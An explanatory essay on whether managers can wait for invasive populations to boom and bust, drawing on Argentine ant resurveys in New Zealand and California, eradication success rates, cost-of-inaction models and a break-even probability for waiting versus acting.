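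Oro and Tirabassi also tried to predict which populations would boom and bust once. They trained a statistical model on 71 of the records, using the wetland, the kind of bird, its diet, habitat, conservation status, body mass and generation time. The model correctly classified 71 per cent of the other 31 records, about three more than the benchmark of 62 per cent, which is roughly what someone would score by answering "boom and bust" every time. The model's task was also easier than a manager's, because it only had to predict whether a bust would occur at some point in the forty years, not when.

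The researchers had expected rainfall to matter, because it controls the water level in many of these wetlands, but the booms and busts didn't line up with unusually wet or dry years. One apparent bust occurred because slender-billed gulls alternated between two wetlands about 20 kilometres apart. A warden who counted at only one of them would have recorded a collapse when the birds had moved to the other.

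These results come from one group of animals in one region. Better predictors may exist for invasive plants or insects, and a model fitted to thousands of records might detect patterns that can't be detected in 71. But few managers will have anything close to forty years of counts by staff who visited almost daily in the breeding season.

Managers who expect an invasive population to boom and bust quickly can dismiss it too early or wait decades for a decline that has not come, as two invasions in the Baltic Sea show. *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability* (2024), a study of invasive worms in the Neva estuary, describes boom and bust as the generally accepted pattern, with numerous exceptions. Researchers first found the worms in the Baltic in 1985, but in most areas their numbers did not rise markedly until the mid-2000s. A non-native crustacean, *Cercopagis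 pengoi*, has been abundant in the eastern Gulf of Finland since the late 1990s and has not yet collapsed.

### How long it takes to be sure

Even if a population does collapse, the manager will not know for several years. In the simulations by Strayer and colleagues, the decline began in year 10, but the more reliable test usually placed it in year 14 or 15. Such a test needs several low counts, because a single low count could be due to an error, a cold spring or the bottom of a cycle. Aagaard and Lockwood required at least three low years before calling a decline a collapse, and a quarter of their collapsed populations still recovered.

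Strayer and colleagues suggest looking for earlier signs. Besides the fenced plots and food measurements, they mention statistical warnings, such as counts that become more variable, that other ecologists have studied in ecosystems close to a sudden change. They offer these as ideas for research, not as tools managers can already use.

Low numbers, even over many years, don't mean a population is finished. Spear, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations*, use the term "sleeper population" for an established population that stays small and apparently harmless until a change in its environment sets off rapid growth. Their main example is Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where students on a class trip in September 2009 netted hundreds of spiny water fleas, a foreign species that nobody had recorded there. By then the lake held billions. Researchers later found from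 sediment cores and museum samples that the water flea had probably lived there for at least ten years, and that a regular monitoring programme had missed it in as many as 200 samplings.

According to a population model, the lake's warm summers had kept the water fleas scarce until an unusually cold summer in 2009 let them multiply. The eggs they produced that year kept their numbers high after warm summers returned.

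This was the water fleas' first surge, not a recovery from a bust. But a manager looking at low counts can't easily tell a population that has collapsed for good from one that a cold summer could trigger. She may not even be able to tell whether any water fleas are left. If each sampling has a 1 per cent chance of catching one, there is about a 13 per cent chance (0.99^200) that 200 samplings will all miss.

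Mediterranean fruit flies in California came back from very low numbers, but people had caused those declines. Emergency crews repeatedly reduced outbreaks until nobody could find a fly, and the outbreaks kept returning. Officials assumed that ships were bringing in new flies, so they concentrated on shipping restrictions. Later analysis of where and when the flies had appeared pointed to a small population that had been there all along.

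Spear and colleagues chose their examples because the populations surged, so the examples can't show how often low populations surge. They list that as an open question, along with how common low populations are. Many may stay low or die out. Given this uncertainty, *The impacts of biological invasions* (2025) reasonably criticises systems that classify a whole species by its impact, because a population that does little harm now could do more under different conditions.

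Better surveys would help. Spear and colleagues describe a search for Asian carp in a Chicago waterway, where crews stunning fish with electric current took 93 person-days to find one carp. Testing the water for traces of carp DNA detected the species in less than one person-day. A manager who suspects a bust could use such a test to check whether any animals remain, although a single negative result would not prove that they are gone.

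Aagaard and Lockwood point out that eradication tends to work better when a population is small, so a severe crash that leaves some survivors may be a good time to attempt it, even if numbers would otherwise have recovered. A manager who waits several years to find out whether the crash will last may miss the chance.

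## Did the Argentine ants of New Zealand die out?

Many of these difficulties came up in a dispute about Argentine ants in New Zealand. At the end of November 2011, researchers at Victoria University of Wellington published the survey that The Economist reported, which found that the ants had vanished from many of their old sites. Eight days later, Darren Ward of Landcare Research, a government research institute, replied that the ants had probably moved, or that the survey had missed them. The species is still widespread in the country, so the dispute is about how many local infestations ended, and why.

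Argentine ants are light brown and about 2.5 millimetres long. Their colonies have many queens, and neighbouring nests cooperate instead of fighting, so the ants can reach very high densities and drive out other ants. They don't sting, but they get into kitchens and protect aphids and other plant pests, whose sugary waste they eat. People first found them in New Zealand in 1990, in Auckland. Stanley and Ward, in *Ant Surveillance & Detection Research*, estimate that the ants spread about 150 metres a year on their own, but people carry them 10 to 72 kilometres a year.

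### What the resurvey found

In 2011, a Victoria University team led by graduate student Meghan Cooling and biologist Philip Lester returned to 150 places where people had recorded Argentine ants between 1990 and 2008. The ants had vanished from 60 of the places, and more than 30 others had only small, sparse populations left, according to Cooling's counts in Live Science's *Invasive Ants Wave White Flag in New Zealand*. The team's 2012 paper in Biology Letters therefore reported a collapse at 40 per cent of sites.

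Cooling's thesis, *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*, puts the average survival of a population at 14.1 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.9 to 15.3 years. No known infestation in New Zealand was more than 21 years old at the time, and 90 of the 150 still had ants, so the average must depend partly on assumptions about how long those 90 would last. The interval allows for chance variation in the sample but would not cover a systematic error, such as failing to find ants that were still there.

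Other ants seemed to come back. The team found few or no other ants where Argentine ants were dense, but other species were abundant around the small remnants. In Auckland, the ants at formerly invaded sites were indistinguishable from those at sites that had never been invaded. The university's press release extended this finding to "biodiversity" in general, which goes further than the thesis. Argentine ants also affect other invertebrates. The thesis reports fewer millipedes where Argentine ants were abundant, although most groups of non-ant arthropods were unaffected, and Stanley and Ward report fewer amphipods (small crustaceans that shred dead leaves) and slower breakdown of leaf litter at invaded sites. The recovery of the ant community doesn't show whether the leaf litter recovered too.

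### A suspected disease

Lester thought native pathogens or parasites had probably killed the ants, but the team had not identified a pathogen. He pointed to the low genetic diversity of New Zealand's Argentine ants, which probably descend from a single nest that came through Australia. Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don’t last in New Zealand* notes that researchers have also used low genetic diversity to explain the species' success worldwide, since closely related nests seldom fight. Low diversity therefore can't by itself explain why the ants would collapse in Auckland and persist elsewhere.

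Lester doubted that climate was the cause. The thesis did find that populations lasted longer in warmer, drier conditions, but Cooling told Live Science that the effect of rainfall in New Zealand was still unclear.

Disease might also have killed off ants that were already weak. In *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022) model a very aggressive consumer that wipes out its best foods and survives on poorer ones. This weakens it, and a disease or some other change can then finish it off. They argue that this could explain unexpected declines of invaders. If it happened to the ants, a virus found in the last nests would be only part of the cause. The model shows that a population can collapse this way, but it doesn't show that Auckland's ants did.

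### The millions saved

Victoria University's *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011) presented the result as a saving of millions on control and eradication. It quoted Lester as saying that natural collapses meant a major saving to taxpayers, and compared this with the forecast cost of up to NZ$68 million a year that The Economist also cited.

That 2002 forecast was for what the ants would cost once they had filled their predicted range. New Zealand saves the full amount only if the ants would otherwise have filled that range and now won't. A population that collapses after 14 years has also had that long to cause damage and be carried to other places. If the ants infest new gardens as fast as they disappear from old ones, the cost shifts to different householders but the total stays about the same.

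Lester, the main scientist behind the claim of a natural collapse, still thought it too risky to leave control to natural forces, according to RNZ's *Research shows invasive ant populations often die out* (2011). His team warned that it was too early to give up on eradication, and he hoped to find the pathogen and use it against the ants.

### Ward's reply

Ward made three objections in Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011). Argentine ants often move their nests, gathering in winter and spreading out in summer, so someone who returns to the same spot may find nothing while the colony is living nearby. Householders and pest control companies had also removed ants from some sites, so those populations had not collapsed on their own. A survey using current methods also had only a 50 to 60 per cent chance of finding the ants. He called it "dangerous" to suppose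 that the ants would disappear if people waited one or two decades.

The 50 to 60 per cent figure appears to come from work that Ward and Margaret Stanley later published as *Site occupancy and detection probability of Argentine ant populations* (2013). Detection probability averaged 55 per cent for baited vials (small tubes of food left out for the ants) but was 89.5 per cent for people searching by eye. Ward's objection is therefore much stronger against a survey that relied on vials than one that relied on searchers.

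Repeated visits help. If each visit has a probability p of finding the ants, and the visits are independent, the chance that all of n visits miss them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each visit has a 55 per cent chance of detecting the ants at an occupied site, surveyors will miss them at 45 per cent of occupied sites after one visit, 20 per cent after two and 9 per cent after three. Ward and Stanley concluded that a site needs three surveys before anyone can be confident whether the ants are there. Searching by eye misses the ants at about 10 per cent of occupied sites after one visit and about 1 per cent after two.

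How far this undermines the reported collapse depends on the team's search method and number of visits. Neither the university's release nor the abstract of Cooling's thesis gives these details, so the table below covers several possibilities. It estimates how many sites had ants, starting from the 90 where the team found them.

| Search | Chance of finding ants that are present | Sites probably occupied | Sites probably empty |
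|---|---|---|---|
| Vials, one visit | 55% | All 150 | None |
| Vials, two visits | 80% | 113 | 37 (25%) |
| Vials, three visits | 91% | 99 | 51 (34%) |
| By eye, one visit | 89.5% | 101 | 49 (33%) |
| By eye, two visits | 99% | 91 | 59 (39%) |

If the first row is right, the survey gives no evidence of a collapse. A single round of vials would have found ants at only about 83 of the 150 sites even if they still lived at all of them, and the team found them at 90. In the other rows, between a quarter and two-fifths of the populations had disappeared. One detail of the method could therefore determine whether the survey shows no collapse or the loss of a third of the populations.

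The table doesn't account for a few small nests being much easier to miss than a dense infestation. Landcare Research's *Detection of Argentine Ants* calls finding the ants at low densities a critical issue for managing them. Some of the 60 sites recorded as empty probably still had a nest or two. But missed nests can't easily explain why fewer than 60 of the 150 sites still had more than a small remnant. Even if the team overstated how many populations had died out, the ants had declined greatly at most of these sites.

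Householders might have caused some of this by using poison. Stanley and Ward report that the best bait cut ant numbers by 90 to 99 per cent but always left a few small nests alive. A homeowner using a garden-centre product would probably do worse. Poison alone is therefore unlikely to have cleared dozens of infestations, many covering several hectares, but it could have reduced some to remnants that a survey would miss.

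### Sites that gained ants

Ward and Stanley's Auckland data raise a different problem, which better searching would not solve. Searchers checked 175 sites by hand in 2002 and again in 2007. They found Argentine ants at 33 sites the first time and 34 the second. In between, the ants had disappeared from about a third of the sites where they had been and appeared at about 8 per cent of the sites where they had not:

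- 33 sites had ants in 2002, and about 11 of these had lost them by 2007.
- 142 sites had no ants in 2002, and about 12 of these had gained them by 2007.
- 33 − 11 + 12 = 34.

Someone revisiting only the 33 infested sites would have reported that a third of the populations had collapsed, even though the number of infested sites had risen by one. Cooling's team revisited only places where the ants had been recorded, so their survey could detect losses but not gains. This method tends to show a decline even where the total is steady, as does measuring a fall from the highest count on record.

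The two research groups' findings agree more closely than their press releases suggest. If populations last 14.1 years on average and have the same chance of dying out every year, about 30 per cent should disappear within five years. In Auckland, the ants disappeared from 33 per cent of occupied sites in five years. Some of those apparent losses were probably nests that surveyors missed or colonies that had moved, and real populations may not die out at a constant rate. Still, both sets of data suggest that individual infestations often don't last. In Auckland, new infestations replaced the lost ones. The other group didn't test for this.

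The answer depends on the size of the area a manager is responsible for. The owner of one infested garden may have some reason to hope that the ants will disappear, but a regional council paying for control across Auckland had no reason to expect its costs to fall between 2002 and 2007.

### The ants of California

*Historical resurvey indicates no decline in Argentine ant site occupancy* (Menke and Holway, 2020) supports Ward's point about moving nests. Menke and Holway returned to 145 places in coastal southern California 12 to 14 years after the original surveys and searched within 25 metres of each original point for up to 45 minutes. The share of places with Argentine ants fell only slightly, from 85 to 79 per cent.

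They then went back to the urban places that seemed to have lost their ants and searched up to 200 metres away, a check that a resurvey needs before anyone reports a disappearance. In 2019 they found ants near six of these eight places, on average about 80 metres from the original point. They suspected that dry conditions had made the colonies draw back, perhaps because residents were watering their gardens less, and that pesticides may have contributed in some places.

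The same study also suggests that moving nests explain only some of the New Zealand disappearances. Of the 93 urban places with ants in 2006, only seven had none within 25 metres in 2018. If nests in New Zealand left the search area equally often, this would account for about 11 of the 60 disappearances. The true number could be larger, since colonies may move more in New Zealand than in California, or Cooling's team may have searched smaller areas. The Californian ants had also survived long efforts by the pest control industry to kill them, which is another reason to doubt that householders caused most of the New Zealand losses.

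At many of the places in California where Argentine ants had drawn back, Menke and Holway found established colonies of native ants, sometimes with Argentine ants still living within 100 metres. Native ants can evidently recover on a small patch of ground while the invader remains nearby. This also weakens one of the better arguments for a real collapse, that the return of other ants in Auckland is independent evidence that the Argentine ants had gone.

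Some Californian populations have shrunk, however. Hathaway, Menke and Holway (2025), in *Historical resurveys provide support for abiotic limits to Argentine ant invasion*, resurveyed two protected areas in San Diego County after more than 25 years. At Torrey Pines, the number of sampling points with Argentine ants had fallen from 71 of 95 to 44, none of them new. At Point Loma, it had risen from four of 16 to five. Where traps had once caught Argentine ants but now caught none, the researchers searched again by eye at least twice and put out baits if they still found nothing. These checks found ants at only three points across the two reserves.

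The losses at Torrey Pines were concentrated in sandy soils that hold little water. Earlier experiments suggest that dryness was the cause, because the ants spread when researchers irrigated dry ground and retreated when the irrigation stopped. A park warden could use a soil map to judge where the ants are likely to persist, but the same rule may not hold in New Zealand, where, according to the thesis, less rain was associated with longer survival.

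In northern California, the area occupied by Argentine ants at the Jasper Ridge preserve shrank by about 30 per cent between 1994 and 2020, according to Stanford University's *Stanford survey suggests climate change has reduced the presence of invasive Argentine ants*. Over the same period, the range of a native species, the winter ant, grew by 70 per cent in the spring surveys. But in a patch of habitat in southern California sampled for 21 years, Argentine ants became more abundant and the number of native ground-foraging ant species fell from 14 to four. Because Argentine ants can decline at one site and increase at another in the same state, a 14-year average from New Zealand is a poor guide to how long they will last elsewhere.

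### Collapses in other invasive ants

Researchers have described substantial declines in nearly all the major invasive ant species, including Argentine ants, big-headed ants, red imported fire ants, little fire ants and tawny crazy ants. Cooling later studied yellow crazy ants in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, where seven populations covering between 1.8 and 15 hectares declined substantially or disappeared. This is better evidence of spontaneous decline than the New Zealand survey, because the researchers had surveyed whole populations before and after the declines and could rule out human control. They did not know what caused the declines.

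Lester and a colleague have suggested why such declines might be self-reinforcing. Many invasive ants outcompete their rivals by outnumbering them, and compete badly when scarce. If disease or hunger shrinks a colony, it loses food to its rivals and defends itself less well, so it shrinks further. The two researchers also proposed that pesticides might sometimes delay a natural collapse.

These two ideas seem to conflict. If a thinned colony tends to keep shrinking, poison that thins it should help it collapse. Poison could also delay a collapse, for instance by leaving too few ants for a disease to spread. But a manager would want to see this effect in a comparison of treated and untreated colonies before withholding bait. She also can't use the list of species, or other published reports of busts, to estimate how likely a collapse is.

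### What managers did on the islands

New Zealand authorities initially decided not to try to eradicate Argentine ants after the species arrived in 1990. A Landcare Research bibliography lists a 2002 symposium paper on whether that decision could be revisited.

Harris, Rees and Toft's *Trials to Eradicate Infestations of the Argentine Ant* reports that people discovered the ants on an island reserve in March 2000, which led to calls for an eradication strategy. In the summer of 2001, researchers treated five isolated infestations, three in industrial areas and two in coastal scrub. On the island of Tiritiri Matangi, 14 specialists and volunteers laid insecticide paste every two or three metres across 11 hectares, mostly around the wharf, according to Tiritiri Matangi's *Argentine Ant*.

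As in other eradications, the last survivors were the hardest to eliminate, and Stanley and Ward summed up the problem as "If we can find them, we can kill them". They preferred eradication to control because people move the ants so easily. Among other tools, they used a young detector dog called Rhys, who found the ants in 62 per cent of tests in his first trial and 90 per cent in the next two.

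On Kawau, a larger island in the same gulf, people found the ants at Schoolhouse Bay in 2010. Ward and colleagues describe the response in *Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence in the eradication*. On 3 October 2012, a team of 12 laid bait about every two metres across roughly three hectares, including a 50-metre buffer around the infested area. October is spring in New Zealand, when the colonies are still gathered in fewer places. Crews surveyed the bay four times between March 2013 and February 2014, using three methods that included hand searches and 500 baited vials.

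They then calculated how confident they could be that the ants had gone. If P is the probability before a survey that the ants are gone, and s is the chance that the survey would find any survivors, then after a survey that finds nothing the probability becomes:

P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − s))

Suppose a manager starts with even odds that the ants are gone, and each survey has a 55 per cent chance of finding any survivors. Her confidence rises to 69 per cent after one blank survey, then to 83, 92 and 96 per cent after the next three. The Kawau team used a much more detailed model, described in Landcare Research's *Using surveillance models to provide confidence in the eradication of Argentine ants*. It accounted for how quickly each method's ability to detect ants falls with distance. By coincidence, it also gave 96 per cent.

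The Kawau team therefore required much stronger evidence that the ants were gone than one visit can provide. In the simple example, after one survey that finds no ants, there is still nearly a one in three chance that some are alive. A manager who stops control because she believes a population has collapsed on its own should want at least as much evidence as one who has just poisoned it, since she has less reason to expect the ants to be gone.

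### The ants in New Zealand now

The government encyclopedia Te Ara describes the Argentine ant as well established in much of the North Island and parts of the South Island, although it doesn't get far into native forest. Landcare Research's account of the Kawau work added that people were increasingly finding it on offshore islands. Both sources describe where the ant lives but don't count infestations, so they can't show whether there are fewer than in 2011. The Department of Conservation's current page, *Argentine ants*, still calls the species a serious threat to the country's biodiversity and advises householders on how to recognise and poison the ants.

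## What is lost by waiting?

New Zealand's authorities decided early on not to try to eradicate Argentine ants, and crews have since had to clear them from one island bay at a time. A delay like this can lose the chance to eradicate an invader. It can also cost money, and it gives the invader time to do damage that may last after the invader is gone. Sometimes the population declines as managers hoped, but the harm continues because another invader has taken over. The speed of the population's spread strongly affects some of these losses but hardly affects others.

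### The chance to eradicate

According to *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand*, the factors researchers most often link to successful eradication, apart from stopping the weed from coming back, are the size of the infestation and how long the seeds survive in the soil.

Much of the evidence on how an infestation's size affects eradication comes from California, where Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn (2002) studied attempts to eradicate 53 infestations of 18 weed species over 28 years. EPPO, the plant health organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises their results by gross area, meaning the whole area where a weed is scattered and crews have to search. Crews eradicated almost all infestations smaller than one hectare, about 30 per cent of those between 1 and 100 hectares, and about 25 per cent of those between 100 and 1,000. Above 1,000 hectares,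 eradication was very unlikely with the money agencies usually commit.

Most of the chance of success is therefore lost very early. The odds fall from near certainty to about one in three as a weed spreads from half a hectare to five, but they barely change as it spreads from 50 hectares to 500. The sample has so few infestations that this small difference could be random. Agencies also choose which infestations to attack, and probably take on a large one only when it looks unusually manageable, so the odds for a typical large infestation may be worse than one in four.

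The cost of eradication keeps rising as an invasion spreads, even where the chance of success doesn't change much. In past eradications of mammals and plants, the cost per hectare fell by roughly a tenth each time the area doubled. At that rate, clearing 100 hectares costs about 50 times as much as clearing one, and clearing 1,000 costs about 350 times as much.

How long a manager has before an infestation outgrows her depends on its speed. If an invader advances v metres a year in every direction from a single point, the number of years it takes to cover an area of A square metres is:

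t = √(A/π) / v

| Area covered | Years at 5 metres a year | Years at 50 metres a year | Years at 150 metres a year | Californian success rate beyond this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hectare | 11 | 1.1 | 0.4 | About 30% |
| 100 hectares | 113 | 11 | 3.8 | About 25% |
| 1,000 hectares | 357 | 36 | 12 | Very low |

Spreading at 150 metres a year, the Argentine ants would outgrow a hectare in under five months. A plant that spreads five metres a year would take eleven years, so a manager would lose very little by studying it for two years first. The formula holds only if nobody carries the invader to new places. If people do, new patches can start many kilometres away, and the area to search may grow a hundredfold in one summer.

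A larger and more varied set of campaigns also suggests that success depends mainly on the size of the infestation. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, collected 136 attempts to eradicate 75 species of invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases, of which 49 per cent succeeded. They tested the effects of the infestation's size, the speed of the response, how well the authorities had prepared, and whether the campaign was on an island. Only size had a clear effect. Even so, 32 per cent of campaigns covering a whole country, American state or Canadian province succeeded.

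The finding that slow responses did about as well as fast ones is weaker evidence for waiting than it looks. Where nobody knew when a species had arrived, Pluess and colleagues measured the response time from its first record. If crews attacked a beetle one month after somebody noticed it, the response time would be one month, even if the beetle had been spreading unseen for ten years. Authorities had also responded within a year in 74 per cent of the campaigns, which left few slow responses to compare. Slower responses were estimated to do worse, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect.

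The effect of size may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers counted every campaign still running at the end of 2009 as a failure, and large campaigns usually take longer. The overall success rate may also be too high for a park warden to rely on, since 62 per cent of the campaigns dealt with pests in artificial habitats such as farmland and glasshouses, and it is easier to remove a pest from a glasshouse than from a marsh.

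For mammals on islands, waiting often lowers the odds of eradication much less. Pluess and colleagues cite a database of vertebrate eradications on islands that listed 784 successes and only 88 failures. Rats that have already filled an island have nowhere left to spread, so a manager who waits ten years probably faces much the same job. But the rats eat the island's birds in the meantime, and may eat all of them. Not every eradication on an island is easy, though. Only four of 30 projects to remove plants from the Galápagos succeeded.

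### The cost of inaction

Ahmed, Hudgins and colleagues (2022), in *Managing biological invasions*, think managers delay acting because nobody has given them a financial reason to spend money early, so they built a model to provide one. The "cost of inaction" is the total cost of an invasion when management starts late, minus the total if management had started at once. Both totals include damage and spending on control.

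Suppose that trapping a lake's crayfish now would cost $50,000, and the crayfish would do $10,000 of damage before the trappers finished. If trapping starts in five years, it will cost $300,000 and the damage will come to $100,000. The cost of inaction is $400,000 minus $60,000, or $340,000. But this assumes that the early trapping would work. If it failed, the manager would have spent the first $50,000 and would still face most of the later costs.

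The same doubt applies to the largest published figure. *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2022) estimates that delays have added about $1.2 trillion to the cost of invasions worldwide, compared with immediate management. Managers have never always acted immediately, so the figure depends on assumptions about how well they would have done. Because it is a global total, a manager also can't use it to work out what a delay would cost in her own lake.

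*Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* attempts something closer to that, for five foreign mammals in Japan. It combines two curves. One is the logistic curve, which gives the density of the population as a share, z, of what the habitat can support. The other converts density into damage. For the squirrel, the mongoose and the civet in the study, the curve that fitted best was approximately:

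share of long-run damage done so far = 2 / (1 + e^(10(1 − z)))

When the habitat is half full, only about 1 per cent of the long-run damage has happened. The share is 11 per cent when the habitat is 71 per cent full, half when it is 89 per cent full, and nine-tenths when it is 98 per cent full. At the civet's estimated growth rate, the habitat takes about 14 years to go from half full to 89 per cent full, and the accumulated damage grows nearly fortyfold in that time. Costs for the nutria and the raccoon began to climb at somewhat lower densities and slowed before the habitat was full.

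The table gives the model's estimates of when costs began to climb steeply and how long they then took to reach 90 per cent of the long-run total. Damage is in millions of 2017 US dollars.

| Species | First recorded | Years until costs surged | Length of surge in years | Damage by the last report | Projected damage by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 1962 | 44 | 16 | 45.2 | 57.2 |
| Nutria | 1939 | 62 | 17 | 18.5 | 21.3 |
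| Masked palm civet | 1943 | 62 | 20 | 56.8 | 83.2 |
| Pallas's squirrel | 1935 | 70 | 14 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Small Indian mongoose | 1910 | 78 | 35 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

If these estimates are roughly right, an official who looked at Japan's raccoons after thirty years and saw little damage would have been badly misled. A delay of a few years near the beginning would add little damage. It would be far more expensive to let the population approach the density at which costs surge, and by then the animals would occupy most of their habitat and be much harder to eradicate.

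The growth rate determines how soon this happens. In a worked example, halving the growth rate delayed the start of the surge from year 3 to year 6 and lengthened the surge from 21 years to 42. The long-run damage stayed the same, because in this model slower growth only postpones it. A manager with a slow invader therefore has longer to decide, but she doesn't save money in the end unless she uses the time.

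The exact figures are uncertain because nobody counted the animals. The researchers inferred each population's growth from between 9 and 18 years of damage reports, which began when the species had already been in Japan for decades. They acknowledge that some of the surge could come from people noticing and reporting damage that had previously gone unrecorded.

The model also fits data that have nothing to do with a growing population. To show this, the researchers drew ten yearly costs at random between zero and $1 million and fitted the curve to their running total. The curve explained 96 per cent of the variation and projected that the total would level off at about $11.3 million. But costs drawn this way average $500,000 a year, however many years are added, so the total would pass $11.3 million and keep rising. Almost any running total is smooth enough to fit a curve of this kind, so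 a good fit to the raccoon's costs is weak evidence that they will level off.

The levelling-off may understate the damage done by waiting. A raccoon population that has reached its maximum size presumably still eats crops every year, but the model treats further damage as negligible once total damage nears its limit. But the projections could also be too high, because they assume that control will only continue on its past trend, and governments often spend more on control as damage mounts.

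### Damage that outlasts the boom

Even if an invasive population is going to collapse, a manager who waits has to accept any damage it does first. The University of Bern's *Global study reveals tempo of invasive species' impacts* (2025) summarises a study in *Science*, led by the ecologist Madhav Thakur, which found that invasive plants reduce native plant diversity more the longer they are present, but that changes to soil carbon and nutrients often fade as an invasion ages. The university says such results can help managers judge where to act fast and where patient monitoring is wiser.

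A manager who cares mainly about soil could reasonably take this as support for waiting, but one protecting a rare meadow flower could not. The study relates harm to the age of an invasion, but an old invasion isn't necessarily declining, so the study doesn't show whether native plants recover after an invasive population collapses.

Speek, Schaminée and colleagues (2015), in *Local dominance of exotic plants declines with residence time*, found that the longer exotic plants had been present, the less they tended to dominate the places where they grew. They raise the possibility that enemies in the soil gradually come to limit the plants. Native diversity can keep falling even as dominance declines, because a plant that no longer dominates a meadow may still be too abundant for a rare orchid to survive there.

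Finding out what happens after a bust requires counts of the native species from before the boom, and the Florida Everglades has them. African jewelfish, small fish that eat invertebrates and other fish, reached Everglades National Park in 2000 and stayed scarce for twelve years. Then their density rose 25-fold in one year. By 2016 they made up a quarter to a half of the total weight of fish, and by 2018 their population had collapsed.

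*Do community changes persist after irruptive population dynamics?* (Flood, Loftus and Trexler, 2024) uses counts of fish trapped at two sites since 1978 and at more sites since 1996. At the two older sites, lake chubsuckers fell by 76 per cent during the jewelfish boom, sailfin mollies by 70 per cent and eastern mosquitofish by 61 per cent. Spotted sunfish, which grow larger than jewelfish, increased by 86 per cent.

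The evidence on recovery is mixed. Pintar and co-authors found in 2023 that four common native fishes returned after the bust to the densities expected for the water levels at the time, the kind of recovery that people who favor restraint would predict. But Flood and colleagues looked at the whole community, meaning which species were there and in what proportions. Four years after the bust, it had not returned to its earlier state and was statistically indistinguishable from the community during the boom. At the two older sites, most of the fish that had declined were still as scarce as during the boom, or scarcer.

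These findings can both be right. In an area that often dries out, a fish can be as common as the water level predicts and still be rarer than it was ten years earlier. A few species can also recover while the overall mix of species stays different. It is harder to say how much of the lasting change the jewelfish caused. The fish communities had been shifting for decades before the jewelfish arrived, although mostly in a different direction. The phase of the invasion accounted for 22 per cent of the variation among fish communities, but only 4 per cent among communities of snails, insects and other invertebrates, where the model left 90 per cent of the variation unexplained.

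Whether the change matters also depends on what people want from the Everglades. Egrets and herons eat several of the fish that declined, and bringing back large colonies of wading birds is a main aim of a restoration effort expected to cost more than $20 billion. But nobody knows whether the birds suffered, and during the boom little blue herons ate more jewelfish than any other prey.

It is also unclear what managers lost by leaving the jewelfish alone in the twelve quiet years. Eradicating fish scattered through such a large wetland may never have been possible, in which case managers did not lose that chance by waiting. Even so, Flood and colleagues think the best time to act is when numbers are low. The jewelfish are scarce again, and a drought or some other disturbance could set off another boom.

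Recovery varied in other invasions that Flood and colleagues describe. Rusty crayfish, a North American species that people have spread beyond its native range, declined in a group of lakes for 33 years. The water plants there recovered fully, but the snails that live on them recovered only partly. In Australia, native animals did not recover after cane toads declined. In Lake Gatun in Panama, native fish had not recovered 45 years after peacock bass, a predatory fish, altered the lake, even though the bass were fairly scarce by then.

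Speed of spread matters less here than for eradication. A fast invader reaches more places before it declines, so it can do this kind of damage more widely. But an invader that never leaves one lake can still wipe out a snail species that lives only there, and the snail will not return when the invader declines.

### When harm and numbers part company

A manager who uses an invader's numbers to judge its harm can be wrong in either direction. *GIRAE*, a paper on measuring the total impact of invasions, builds on an older formula that breaks impact into three parts:

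total impact = range × abundance × effect of each individual

A survey that counts animals in one place measures only their abundance. The harm to zooplankton in the Hudson River probably eased because each zebra mussel came to have a smaller effect, not because there were fewer mussels. If 1,000 mussels that each filter a litre of water an hour are replaced by 1,000 that each filter a quarter of a litre, total filtering falls by three-quarters but the count stays the same.

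A manager who counted only the invasive mussels would have missed this relief. But relief came late for the river's native mussels and clams, which had already lost most of their numbers before their decline stopped and could recover only where some had survived.

Managers could make the opposite error with the peacock bass, which affected Lake Gatun at densities below one fish per 20 square metres. A warden who found so few fish in her nets could easily conclude that the invader no longer mattered.

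Replacement by another invasive species can hide even more harm, as when quagga mussels took over from zebra mussels in much of the Great Lakes. Suppose a survey of one reef finds that zebra mussels have dropped from 1,000 per square metre to 100, while quagga mussels have gone from none to 3,000. Someone counting only zebra mussels would report a 90 per cent decline, even though the total number of non-native mussels had about tripled.

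Acting sooner against the zebra mussels might not have prevented this loss. Quagga mussels would probably have arrived anyway, and they might have spread faster on newly cleared reefs. So the loss comes less from the delay than from counting on a benefit that never comes. It depends on whether a stronger competitor can reach the same water, not on how fast the first invader spreads.

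## When does waiting cost less than acting?

A manager who waits may lose the chance to eradicate an invader, but if she acts, she may waste money removing a population that was about to collapse. The better choice depends on how much each mistake would cost and how likely the population is to collapse on its own. Waiting has a lower expected cost than acting now if the chance of collapse is above the break-even probability, which can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

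### The break-even probability

Suppose a manager can either remove an invader now or leave it alone. Three costs matter:

- A is the cost of acting now.
- B is the damage she suffers before a bust, if one comes.
- K is the damage plus the cost of later control, if no bust comes.

If p is the chance of a bust, waiting costs pB + (1 − p)K on average. This is less than A when:

p > (K − A) / (K − B)

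The formula applies when B is below A and A is below K. If B is above A, no value of p justifies waiting, because even a certain bust would cost more than removal. If both B and K are below A, the invader does less harm than removing it would cost, so the manager should leave it alone even if it will never decline.

A manager loses K − A if she waits for a collapse that never comes, and A − B if she removes a population that would have collapsed anyway. The break-even probability of collapse is the first loss divided by the sum of the two. The table applies this formula to two hypothetical invaders, with all costs given as multiples of the cost of acting now.

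| | Fast spreader | Slow spreader |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting now (A) | 1 | 1 |
| Damage before a bust (B) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Damage and later control if no bust comes (K) | 5 | 1.4 |
| Loss from waiting in vain (K − A) | 4 | 0.4 |
| Loss from acting needlessly (A − B) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Break-even probability | 89% | 33% |

For the fast-spreading species, a manager needs to be nearly certain that the population will collapse on its own before she decides to wait. For the slow-spreading species, a one in three chance of collapse is enough, because acting needlessly costs more than waiting for a collapse that doesn't happen.

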